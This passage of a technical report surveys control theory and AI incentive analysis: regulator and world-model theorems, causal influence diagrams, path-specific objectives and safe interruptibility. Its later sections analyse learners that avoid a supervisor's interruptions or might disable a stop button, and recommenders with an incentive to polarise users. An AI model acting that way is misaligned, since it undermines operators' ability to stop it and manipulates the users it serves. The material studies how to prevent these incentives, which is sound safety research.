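The theorem's assumptions contain much of its conclusion. A controller that senses the disturbance could set u = −d and regulate perfectly with no memory. The theorem does not apply to this controller, because the sensor keeps driving it while the error is zero. Wonham's second result covers such cases by requiring robustness. If regulation stays perfect while the parameters of the exosystem, controller and plant vary separately over a rich enough range, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. The controller u = −d is not robust in this sense, since an actuator that is 10 percent too weak leaves a tenth of the disturbance uncancelled.

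The theorem does not require the controller to contain a copy of the plant. The integrator does not encode how quickly x decays, and it would remove the error from many other plants.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a broader, better-known claim in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model.

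In their setup, a system is in a random state S, the regulator sees S exactly and chooses an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimises the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In the first, the regulator's action gives 20 degrees. In the second, it tosses a coin between an action that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 25. The outcome is then 20 degrees with probability 3/4 and 25 degrees with probability 1/4, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the 20-degree action in the second state, the entropy would be zero.

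More generally, if a regulator randomises between actions with different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more likely overall. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions with the same outcome, which Conant and Ashby count as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, and they call such a function a model.

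A constant function can qualify as a model. In the earlier case where shutdown alone dealt with every disturbance, a regulator that always shuts the reactor down is optimal and simple, so it counts as a model of the disturbances even though it never responds to them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

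In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that a regulator could copy its input to its output and still count as a model. He also points out that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. In his first repairs, the regulator receives only some data X and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's choice then depends on X only through the posterior, the belief state given X. This shows that the regulator behaves like one that computes the posterior first, but it may not compute the posterior internally.

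His main repair adds memory. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and later receives a second signal Y that determines which decision problem it faces. Suppose M contains as little information as optimal play allows, and that for any two different posteriors, some value of Y requires different play. Then two values of X lead to the same M if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

The cooling jacket from the previous section shows why the later problems matter. Gauge readings have given the controller a probability p that the jacket is blocked. Running with a blocked jacket costs 20, and the controller must either clean the jacket or run, with no option to test. If cleaning always costs 10, the controller should clean whenever p is above 0.5, so it can store one bit recording whether p is above that threshold. If it will learn the cost of cleaning only later, and the cost could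 be anything from 0 to 20, it should clean whenever p is above the cost divided by 20. At a cost of 17, for example, it should run if p is 0.8 and clean if p is 0.94. Any two different probabilities call for different actions at some cost, so the controller must store p itself.

Wentworth's conditions are strict. Information must arrive in at least two stages, memory must be scarce, and the regulator must be exactly optimal. A controller with memory to spare could keep the raw readings and still act optimally without storing a posterior.

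### Whose model is it?

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that do not use one. On this view, neither result is even evidence that internal models are necessary. For Thobani, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those representations to guide its behaviour. The regulator that always shuts the reactor down clearly fails this test. The integrator is a harder case, because 25z comes to equal the disturbance and drives the action, but the integrator's only prediction is that the disturbance will not change.

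Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that some models are trivial and leave the question to an outside observer, who chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set R of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

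When the agent is in internal state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after an action and a sensor reading, the belief attached to the agent's new internal state includes every environment state that is still possible. The agent is a good regulator exactly when the observer can interpret it as holding such beliefs and always believing that its goal is met.

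For the controller that counts through a three-step heating cycle, each internal state corresponds to a belief in one particular phase. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the theorem gives it one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with their internal state as they eliminate suspects.

Their theorem covers deterministic systems in discrete time and does not require the agent to observe its environment fully. It is general because its assumptions are weak, and it does not support Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must start by building a model. The beliefs attributed to a machine also depend on the choice of R. For a particular controller, it is more informative to ask how much the attributed belief varies with the controller's internal state.

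### What a controller can forget

A controller with a fixed objective can usually discard most of what it observes. State abstraction merges states that the controller does not need to distinguish. Merging two states is safe if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each merged group. In the reactor whose cost omits temperature, all states with the same output error can merge, whatever their temperature. This leaves the one-variable model dx1/dt = u, which is enough to find the optimal rule, u = −x1.

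Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely when an incomplete model is good enough. Reinforcement learning often plans with Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a score, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ·v(s′)]

The update for a policy and a scoring function is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected score of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and scoring functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other respect.

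The more policies and functions the set includes, the fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. With 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 360 free parameters. Four sufficiently different policies and five independent scoring functions leave at most 200 of these undetermined. Ten such functions with the same policies determine all 360, so only the true model remains.

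Grimm and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, since a smaller model saves memory and computation. They also prove that when the available models are limited, the usual method of fitting a model to observed transitions can miss a value-equivalent one among them. They think value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), criticises classical model learning because it may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

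The difficulty comes when the controller's purpose changes. Suppose a plant fills barrels with two types of liquid, A and B. A sensor shows the type as the liquid arrives, but nothing shows it once the barrel is closed. The controller receives a reward of 1 for each full barrel of either type. The two types fill equally fast, so the controller can merge them into a single state, "full barrel", without performing worse.

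Later, the designer changes the objective so that the controller earns 1 for sending a barrel of A to customers or a barrel of B to waste treatment, and loses 1 for a mistake. A controller that recorded each barrel's type earns 1 per barrel. If 70 percent of barrels contain A, a controller that merged the types can do no better than send everything to customers, which earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It has the right objective and a working sensor, but planning again cannot recover the type of a barrel it has already filled. For future barrels, it first has to learn to store the type.

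In Grimm and colleagues' terms, the new objective adds a scoring function that separates A from B, so the merged model is no longer equivalent. Likewise, one bit was enough in the jacket example until the cost of cleaning could vary.

### World models in general agents

If each new task reduces what a controller can discard, a controller that can handle enough tasks might have to store nearly everything about its environment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make versions of this idea precise.

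Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the utility function fixed and vary the environment. They allow shifts such as setting a variable to a constant or adding a fixed amount to it, and random mixtures of these shifts. They prove that one can almost always reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence utility, given an optimal policy for every such shift.

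The reconstruction works by finding the shifts at which the best decision changes. Suppose a repair crew on standby costs 10, and a blocked jacket without a crew costs 20. The controller should put a crew on standby if the probability of a blockage is above 0.5. Suppose we then block the jacket deliberately with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the controller starts putting a crew on standby when q passes 0.375, the probability of a blockage without our intervention must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

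If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect utility through the environment, which suits prediction tasks but rules out most control problems. It also assumes that some change in the environment changes the best policy. It covers only variables that influence utility, so even a perfectly robust thermostat need not model a piano, even if the furnace it controls cracks the piano's soundboard.

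In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every such combination. The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change, the agent observes everything, and it can get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or alternatives between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Then its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

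|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on 100 attempts at the transition. It takes action a first to bet that at most k attempts will succeed, or action b first to bet that more than k will. If the probability of success, P, is 0.3, an optimal agent starts with b for k up to 29 and with a from 30 onwards, so the value of k at which it switches reveals P.

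For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 with 101 sub-goals and 0.007 with 10,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound with 101 sub-goals is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens. A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals are all settled immediately after the first action. It shows that no procedure can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from a myopic agent's policy, even an optimal one.

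These results are consistent with the reactor controller that ignores temperature. The agents in the theorem can pursue any state of the environment as a goal, so they have a use for every variable in the state. The theorem also shows that a policy encodes the transition probabilities but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent plans with them.

Few real agents are competent at every goal. In tests with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any non-optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently long goal. This is consistent with the earlier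 theorem, which fixes the maximum goal length and allows policies that use the whole history, but it suggests that guarantees covering all goals will rarely apply.

Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions, using goals whose best success probability depends on a single transition. In their example with 100 sub-goals, the error bound for a certified transition is 0.67 percent, versus 5.31 percent under the earlier formula. Certification needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it can be used to check an agent's knowledge but not to discover unknown facts about the environment. In a 625-cell maze, an agent found a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when Lu and colleagues placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

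*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part, if δ is below one half. The conclusion holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. An agent can choose correctly on its first move, act at random from then on, and achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. This explains the apparent conflict with the limits that missing sensors impose.

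Such an agent must already know the transition probabilities, and the theorem does not explain how it could learn them. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the reactor without a thermometer, a controller could achieve every possible goal about its output readings without modeling the temperature.

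## Reading responses and incentives off a causal diagram

Most of the exact results so far relied on a plant's equations or transition probabilities. A designer may know only which variables directly influence which others. That can still be enough to show that a controller has no reason to respond to a variable, or no reason to change it. Everitt and colleagues, whose definition of responding this report uses, give tests that need only a diagram of these influences.

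### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly influences the second. No route along the arrows ever returns to its starting point. There are three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a choice the controller makes.
- A utility node is a quantity that the controller tries to make large. No arrows leave it.
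- A structure node is any other variable.

An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, because it shows what the controller observes when it decides. All other arrows show ordinary causal influences. To calculate from a diagram, we need a function for each node that gives its value from the nodes pointing to it and random background factors. The decision node gets its function when the controller adopts a policy.

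Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use a small example. Mr Jones decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The arrows are

weather → forecast → sprinkler → grass

weather → grass

newspaper → sprinkler

The sprinkler is the decision and the greenness of the grass is the utility.

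### d-separation

Influence runs only along the arrows, but information can also run against them, since a wet lawn is evidence of rain. The test for whether one variable can carry information about another is called d-separation. We list the variables whose values are already known and check every path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is closed if either of these is true:

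- It passes through a known variable at which the arrows do not meet head to head.
- It passes through a variable at which two arrows do meet head to head, and neither this variable nor anything downstream of it is known.

If every path is closed, the two variables are independent, given what is known, in every model with this diagram. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

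The rule about arrows that meet is the less intuitive one. The newspaper and the forecast both point to the sprinkler, and they are independent when we don't know whether it is running. Suppose Mr Jones waters whenever the forecast is dry or the newspaper has arrived. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running and no newspaper can infer that the forecast was dry. Knowing the state of the sprinkler opens the path between the newspaper and the forecast.

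### Four questions about a variable

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the controller can achieve. In the cooling-jacket problem, with a 0.2 probability of a blockage, the best choice without a test has an expected cost of 4. A controller that knew the state of the jacket would clean it only when necessary, at an expected cost of 2, so the information is worth 2.

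To test whether observing a variable could help the controller, we add an information link from the variable to the decision if there isn't one already. We then treat the decision and all the other observations as known, and look for an open path from the variable to a utility that the decision can affect. The variable can't be downstream of the decision, since the controller would then have to observe a result of its choice before choosing.

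The path forecast ← weather → grass is open because Mr Jones doesn't know the weather itself. The path from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass is closed because the sprinkler setting is known. The longer path newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass is open at the sprinkler, where two arrows meet, but closed at the forecast, which Mr Jones has already seen. The newspaper therefore has no value of information.

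*Response incentive.* This, as before, means that every optimal policy responds to the variable. The word "every" matters because some optimal policies respond to irrelevant things. On a day when watering makes no difference, Mr Jones could let the newspaper decide without losing anything. The test removes such cases by constructing what is called the minimal reduction of the diagram:

1. Take each information link in turn, and treat the decision and all the other observations as known.
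2. Look for an open path from the observation to a utility that the decision can affect.
3. If there is none, mark the link as carrying nothing useful.
4. Delete all the marked links.
5. In what remains, look for a path that follows the arrows from the variable in question to the decision.

If step 5 finds no path, there is no response incentive, because some optimal policy ignores every observation whose link step 4 deleted. Under that policy, a change in the variable cannot affect the decision.

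A variable has *value of control* if the controller could do better by choosing how the variable is determined. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a path along the arrows from the variable to a utility. Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, and from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. He would gain nothing from controlling the newspaper, because the first link on its only path to the grass is deleted in the minimal reduction.

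*Instrumental control incentive.* Mr Jones would like to control the weather but can't. An instrumental control incentive exists only if the decision can change utility through the variable, so the test is whether a path follows the arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility. Deleting links doesn't affect this test, because a path that has left the decision cannot return to it.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
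|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Forecast | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Newspaper | no | no | no | no |
| Grass | not applicable | no | yes | yes |

A "yes" in this table means only that the diagram allows the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that when one of their tests fails, no model with that diagram has the incentive, and that when it succeeds, at least one model does. D-separation alone could not prove the second claim, because an open path shows only that a variable may help to predict utility. The best action might still be the same whatever the variable's value. So for each kind of incentive, they constructed a model that has it.

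Value of information and response incentives often go together, but neither implies the other. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Knowing how many students will be ill would help, but nobody can know this in advance. Student illness therefore has value of information but no response incentive, since no policy can respond to it.

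### Predicting grades

The hypothetical university from the first section predicts applicants' grades. Its diagram is

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility.

The direct route from gender to accuracy is closed because it passes through the predicted grade, which is known. The other route goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and on through education, but it is closed at the high school, which the predictor observes. The link from gender carries nothing useful, so we delete it. We keep the link from the high school because the route high school → education → grade → accuracy is open.

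In the diagram that remains, arrows lead from race to the high school and from there to the predicted grade, so there can be a response incentive on race, but not on gender.

A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would have changed it. Suppose applicants come from two schools, whose students average 70 and 62 at university. If accuracy is measured by squared error, the optimal predictions are 70 and 62. An applicant who would have gone to the other school if their race had been different would then have received a prediction 8 points higher or lower. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. A predictor could still treat applicants differently by gender, but only by mistake or indifference, since accuracy doesn't require it.

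They suggest removing the high school from the predictor's inputs, so that no arrows lead from race to the prediction. In the numerical example, the high school was the only useful input, so without it the predictor can do no better than predict 66 for everyone, which adds 16 to its mean squared error.

Removing the school has another consequence:

| | Response incentive | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
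| Race, school observed | yes | no |
| Race, school hidden | no | yes |
| Gender, either way | no | no |

Race adds no useful information while the predictor can see the school, but it becomes useful once the school is hidden because it helps predict the school. If another input, such as a postcode, turned out to depend on race, the predictor would have an incentive to use that input, and the unfairness would return. By checking value of information, a designer can therefore spot this problem before there is a response incentive.

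A response incentive isn't bad in itself. If a system has a shutdown button, its designers want every optimal policy to respond to it.

### Recommending posts

In the other main example, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions so that the user clicks more. The diagram is

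original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks

original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks

posts → influenced opinions

The posts are the decision and clicks are the utility. The diagram has no useless information links, so its minimal reduction is the same as the original. Every variable other than the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only influenced opinions and clicks lie on a path from the posts to the utility, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive.

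Made-up numbers show what the definition measures. Suppose the user starts out moderate, political posts would polarise them, and apolitical posts would leave them as they are. The chance of a click on each post is

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Political posts earn 0.8, since the user becomes polarised, and apolitical posts earn 0.4. The optimal policy is to show political posts. Now let X be the variable in question, here the user's influenced opinions. U_{X_d} is the utility the optimal policy would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, with everything else unchanged. If the system shows political posts to a user with the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks fall to 0.3. There is an instrumental control incentive because

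E[U_{X_d}] = 0.3 ≠ 0.8 = E[U]

Political posts are the worse choice for the user as they were. They win only because they change the user.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. No arrow now leads from influenced opinions to the utility, so the system has no incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to select posts the user would like. In the example, political posts now score 0.3 and apolitical posts 0.4, so the system shows apolitical posts.

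This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data came from users who had already read a long series of political posts, it would predict 0.8 for them, and the system would go back to polarising people. One way to avoid this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

Whether the system *intends* to polarise the user is a separate question, and the answer depends on how intent is defined. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an effect if it would accept some alternative policy as long as the effect was going to happen anyway. By this test the system doesn't intend to polarise, because switching to apolitical posts would reduce clicks from 0.8 to 0.4 even if the user were going to become polarised regardless. *Incentives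 and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds the reverse test, under which an agent intends to influence a variable if its chosen policy would do no better than the alternative without that influence. By this test the system does intend to polarise, because political posts would then get 0.3 clicks, less than the 0.4 from apolitical ones. Carey proves that the same diagram test applies to both kinds of intent and to instrumental control incentives, so the difference between them depends on the numbers.

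### The reactor as a diagram

The reactor whose cost leaves out temperature can be drawn in the same way. For one hour of operation, the arrows are

starting output → valve, starting temperature → valve

starting output → later output, valve → later output

starting temperature → later temperature, valve → later temperature

later output → cost, valve → cost

The valve setting is the decision. Cost takes the place of utility, except that the controller tries to minimize it. The theorems assume that every variable has finitely many possible values, so strictly they apply only to a reactor whose readings are rounded.

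The controller reads the starting temperature from the thermometer, but this link gives it no useful information. The route from the starting temperature through the valve to the cost is closed at the valve. The route that continues from the valve back to the starting output is closed at the starting output, because the controller observes it. The route through the later temperature is also closed, because two arrows meet there and nobody knows its value yet. Once we delete the link, no path remains from the starting temperature to the valve or the cost, so the starting temperature has no value of information, response incentive, value of control or instrumental control incentive.

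This agrees with the optimal rule u = −x1, but we found it without solving a Riccati equation, and it holds for any reactor with these arrows, linear or not. The four tests don't show that every movement of the valve heats or cools the reactor. This is a side effect, like the damage to the piano's soundboard, and instrumental control incentives don't include side effects.

Carey adds a fifth concept, the impact incentive, to cover them. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than some chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The test is whether the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision. The reactor's temperature passes this test. If the baseline is to leave the valve alone, the whole runaway counts as impact.

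Adding arrows to the diagram can change the other answers. If heat speeds up production, an arrow runs from the starting temperature to the later output. The thermometer link then carries useful information, and the controller may have to respond to it. If the designer adds temperature to the cost, an arrow runs from the later temperature to the cost, and the controller can also have an incentive to control that temperature.

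A causal diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't show whether an incentive is strong enough to matter. The arrow from temperature to the objective is the same whether the designer gives temperature a weight of one or one millionth. Yet with the smaller weight, the optimal controller still lets the temperature run away over five hours, as the regulator's equations showed.

### Removing an incentive on purpose

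Some variables are hard to put into an objective. Few people would want to write down which political opinions a recommender should encourage, for example. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They train the agent so that it has no incentive to control a delicate variable, instead of rewarding particular values of that variable.

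Their method chooses a default action ā and works out the values Z_ā that the delicate variables would take under it. It then scores each candidate action a by

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The delicate variables develop as they would have under the default, and everything else develops as it would under a. This objective is called path-specific because it counts only the effects of a that don't pass through the delicate variables. In the recommendation example, if the default is apolitical posts, political posts again score 0.3 and apolitical posts 0.4.

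The calculation needs an estimate of Z_ā, and the most principled way to get one is to simulate a trusted policy. Where this isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable usually evolves, or hold it at its present value, as when a system is rewarded for clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, also amount to path-specific objectives.

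An agent can still respond to a variable after its incentive to control that variable is removed. In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates each action as if the person will stay where they are now, so it takes the long way and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way.

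That difference shows up when the agent makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it used the open path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, its average was 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1.

They also tested trained systems, in a simulation where small neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more loyal, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. The networks learn from clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose users have developed predictable tastes. The path-specific version calculated the selection scores as if the networks had not influenced those tastes.

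User preferences drifted less by the end of the 2,000 training steps. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 percent longer. A different remedy, which moves the networks to new groups of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end.

These methods removed an incentive for the networks to change users' preferences, but none of them stopped the drift. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed people the same topics repeatedly.

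The same can happen in the table of click rates. Suppose moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. Under the repaired objective, political posts now score 0.5 against 0.4, so the system shows them and the user becomes polarised as before, even though the system has no incentive to polarise anyone.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate variable must also be stable. This means that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. A single counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but they expect stability to be hard to prove.

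The reactor's temperature is unstable. The path-specific objective gives the controller no incentive to control it, as intended, and the temperature runs away as a side effect of ordinary valve movements. Carey recommends path-specific objectives where the concern is manipulation and other kinds of change are acceptable. If the designer knows where the variable should stay, a penalty on its distance from that value is more suitable, because it gives the controller an incentive to control the variable.

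The score is also hard to measure in practice, because it combines one action with the opinions that a different action would have produced, and nobody can observe this combination. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the score, though a simulator can calculate it. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) that makes some natural assumptions and uses gradual shifts in users' behaviour to infer how they would have clicked.

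### More than one decision

The four tests are for a single decision. One way to apply them to a longer task is to treat the whole policy as one decision, but then we can't tell which step an incentive belongs to. Another is to look at one decision and hold the policies for the others fixed, but then the answer can depend on those policies.

Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens at 9-9, where an agent sets one dial and then the other. If the first dial is at 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second, because setting it to 9 opens the lock. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so there is no incentive. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under some optimal policy, or under some policy. In the lock example,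 the incentive exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy.

The single-decision tests can still rule out response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives. Carey proves that if we redraw every other decision as an ordinary random variable and the test for one of these incentives finds none, that incentive is absent in all four senses.

Value of information is harder to extend, because an earlier decision can carry a message. Suppose the reactor's day shift reads the gauge on the cooling jacket and sets the valve. The night shift sees only the valve and decides whether to clean the jacket. The gauge reading might be useless for setting the valve but still worth having, because the day shift could use the valve setting to tell the night shift what it read.

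*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) solves the problem for diagrams that exclude such cases. In a soluble diagram, anything in earlier decisions and observations that is relevant to a later decision is known when that decision is made. The reactor diagram would be soluble if the night shift could read a complete log. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), also a chapter of Carey's thesis, covers the remaining diagrams. It shows that an observation can matter in many cases where the best existing test couldn't rule it out, but there is still no complete test.

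### Getting the diagram right

All these conclusions depend on having the right arrows. Designers often know them because they built the system and chose its objective. But engineers who had tested the reactor without a thermometer would have no reason to put temperature in their diagram. Carey notes that someone with plenty of experimental data could measure a property such as counterfactual fairness directly, in which case the diagram may be unnecessary.

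Even with complete knowledge of a system, we have to choose which part of it to call the decision-maker. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, which learns a score for each action in each state, estimating the reward it will lead to, and then picks the action with the highest score. If we treat the whole learner as choosing actions to maximise reward, the arrows lead from the action through the next state to the reward, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If we treat only the last step as the decision, with the table of scores already fixed, the utility is the score, which the next state doesn't influence. The effect on the next state then looks like a side effect, although the program is the same.

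Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions to get good scores from a critic while the critic learns to predict reward. A diagram of the actor alone shows no incentive to control the state, yet the actor behaves as if it had one. They suggest using the single-decision tests only when no other part of the system adapts to the change under study. Here the critic adapts by revising its scores after seeing the rewards produced by the actor's effects on the state, and the actor then follows the revised scores.

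## How the update rule decides what is learned

Two learners with the same sensors, actions and reward can end up responding to different variables, because their update rules turn the same experience into different policies. The incentives in the previous section describe optimal policies, but a trained controller has whatever policy its update rule produces, which may be optimal for a slightly different problem.

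### Two learners at a checkpoint

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes. Route A leads to a checkpoint, where the robot can go on and earn 10 or stop and earn 0. Route B earns 8. On half of the trips along route A, a supervisor at the checkpoint forces the robot to stop.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard update rules, both keep a table of scores Q(s, a), which estimate the reward that follows action a in state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, each rule moves the score part of the way towards a target:

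Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest score of any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the score of the action that the robot actually takes in s′)

Let the discount factor γ be 1. Under both rules, the robot learns that continuing from the checkpoint is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Choosing route A gives no immediate reward, so its value depends only on what happens at the checkpoint. Q-learning always uses the higher of the two checkpoint values, so its value for route A is 10. Sarsa uses 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the other half, so its value for route A is 5. The Q-learning robot therefore takes route A, and the Sarsa robot takes route B and avoids the supervisor.

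In the intervention test, the supervisor stops a share p of the trips. Sarsa's learned value for route A is 10(1 − p), so its robot switches to route A when p falls below 0.2. Q-learning's value for route A is 10 for every p below 1. Only Sarsa responds to the rate of interruption, although both algorithms have the same reward and observations.

Because the Q-learning robot ignores the supervisor, it earns less than the Sarsa robot when p is one half, an average of 5 per trip compared with 8. But if the supervisor left, the Q-learning robot would earn 10 from the next trip onwards, while the Sarsa robot would have to try route A again to discover the change.

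The contrast also depends on how the robot records an interruption. Here it records its action as "stop". If it instead recorded "go on" with a reward of 0, both rules would assign going on a value of 5, and both robots would take route B.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. The human only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot can learn to stay inside because it loses reward when it is shut down. In the same way, an agent might learn to disable its stop button.

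They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so that the agent's records look as if it had decided to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it with a small change, which is to compute the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of from the interrupted behaviour. That policy would continue past the checkpoint, so the value of route A returns to 10.

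The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the supervisor stopped every trip, the robot would never observe the reward for continuing. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. One of their schedules makes the button work with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c = 1, the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. They also offer a schedule based on the number of visits to each state, and ask whether the button's reliability could increase faster.

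Ignoring interruptions is not always desirable. If operators shut a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, they would want it to finish delicate work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong note that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Agents whose actions something else can change

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to anything that comes between a policy and the executed action, such as a safety constraint, a worn motor or a supervisor. They represent it as P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects how the agent would behave in other states.

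Without such changes, the usual learning objectives all lead to the same optimal policies. With them, the objectives separate:

- Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world in which nothing changes the agent's actions.
- Ordinary Sarsa, if it converges, allows for changes to later actions but not to the present one.
- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, allow for every change that affects the total.

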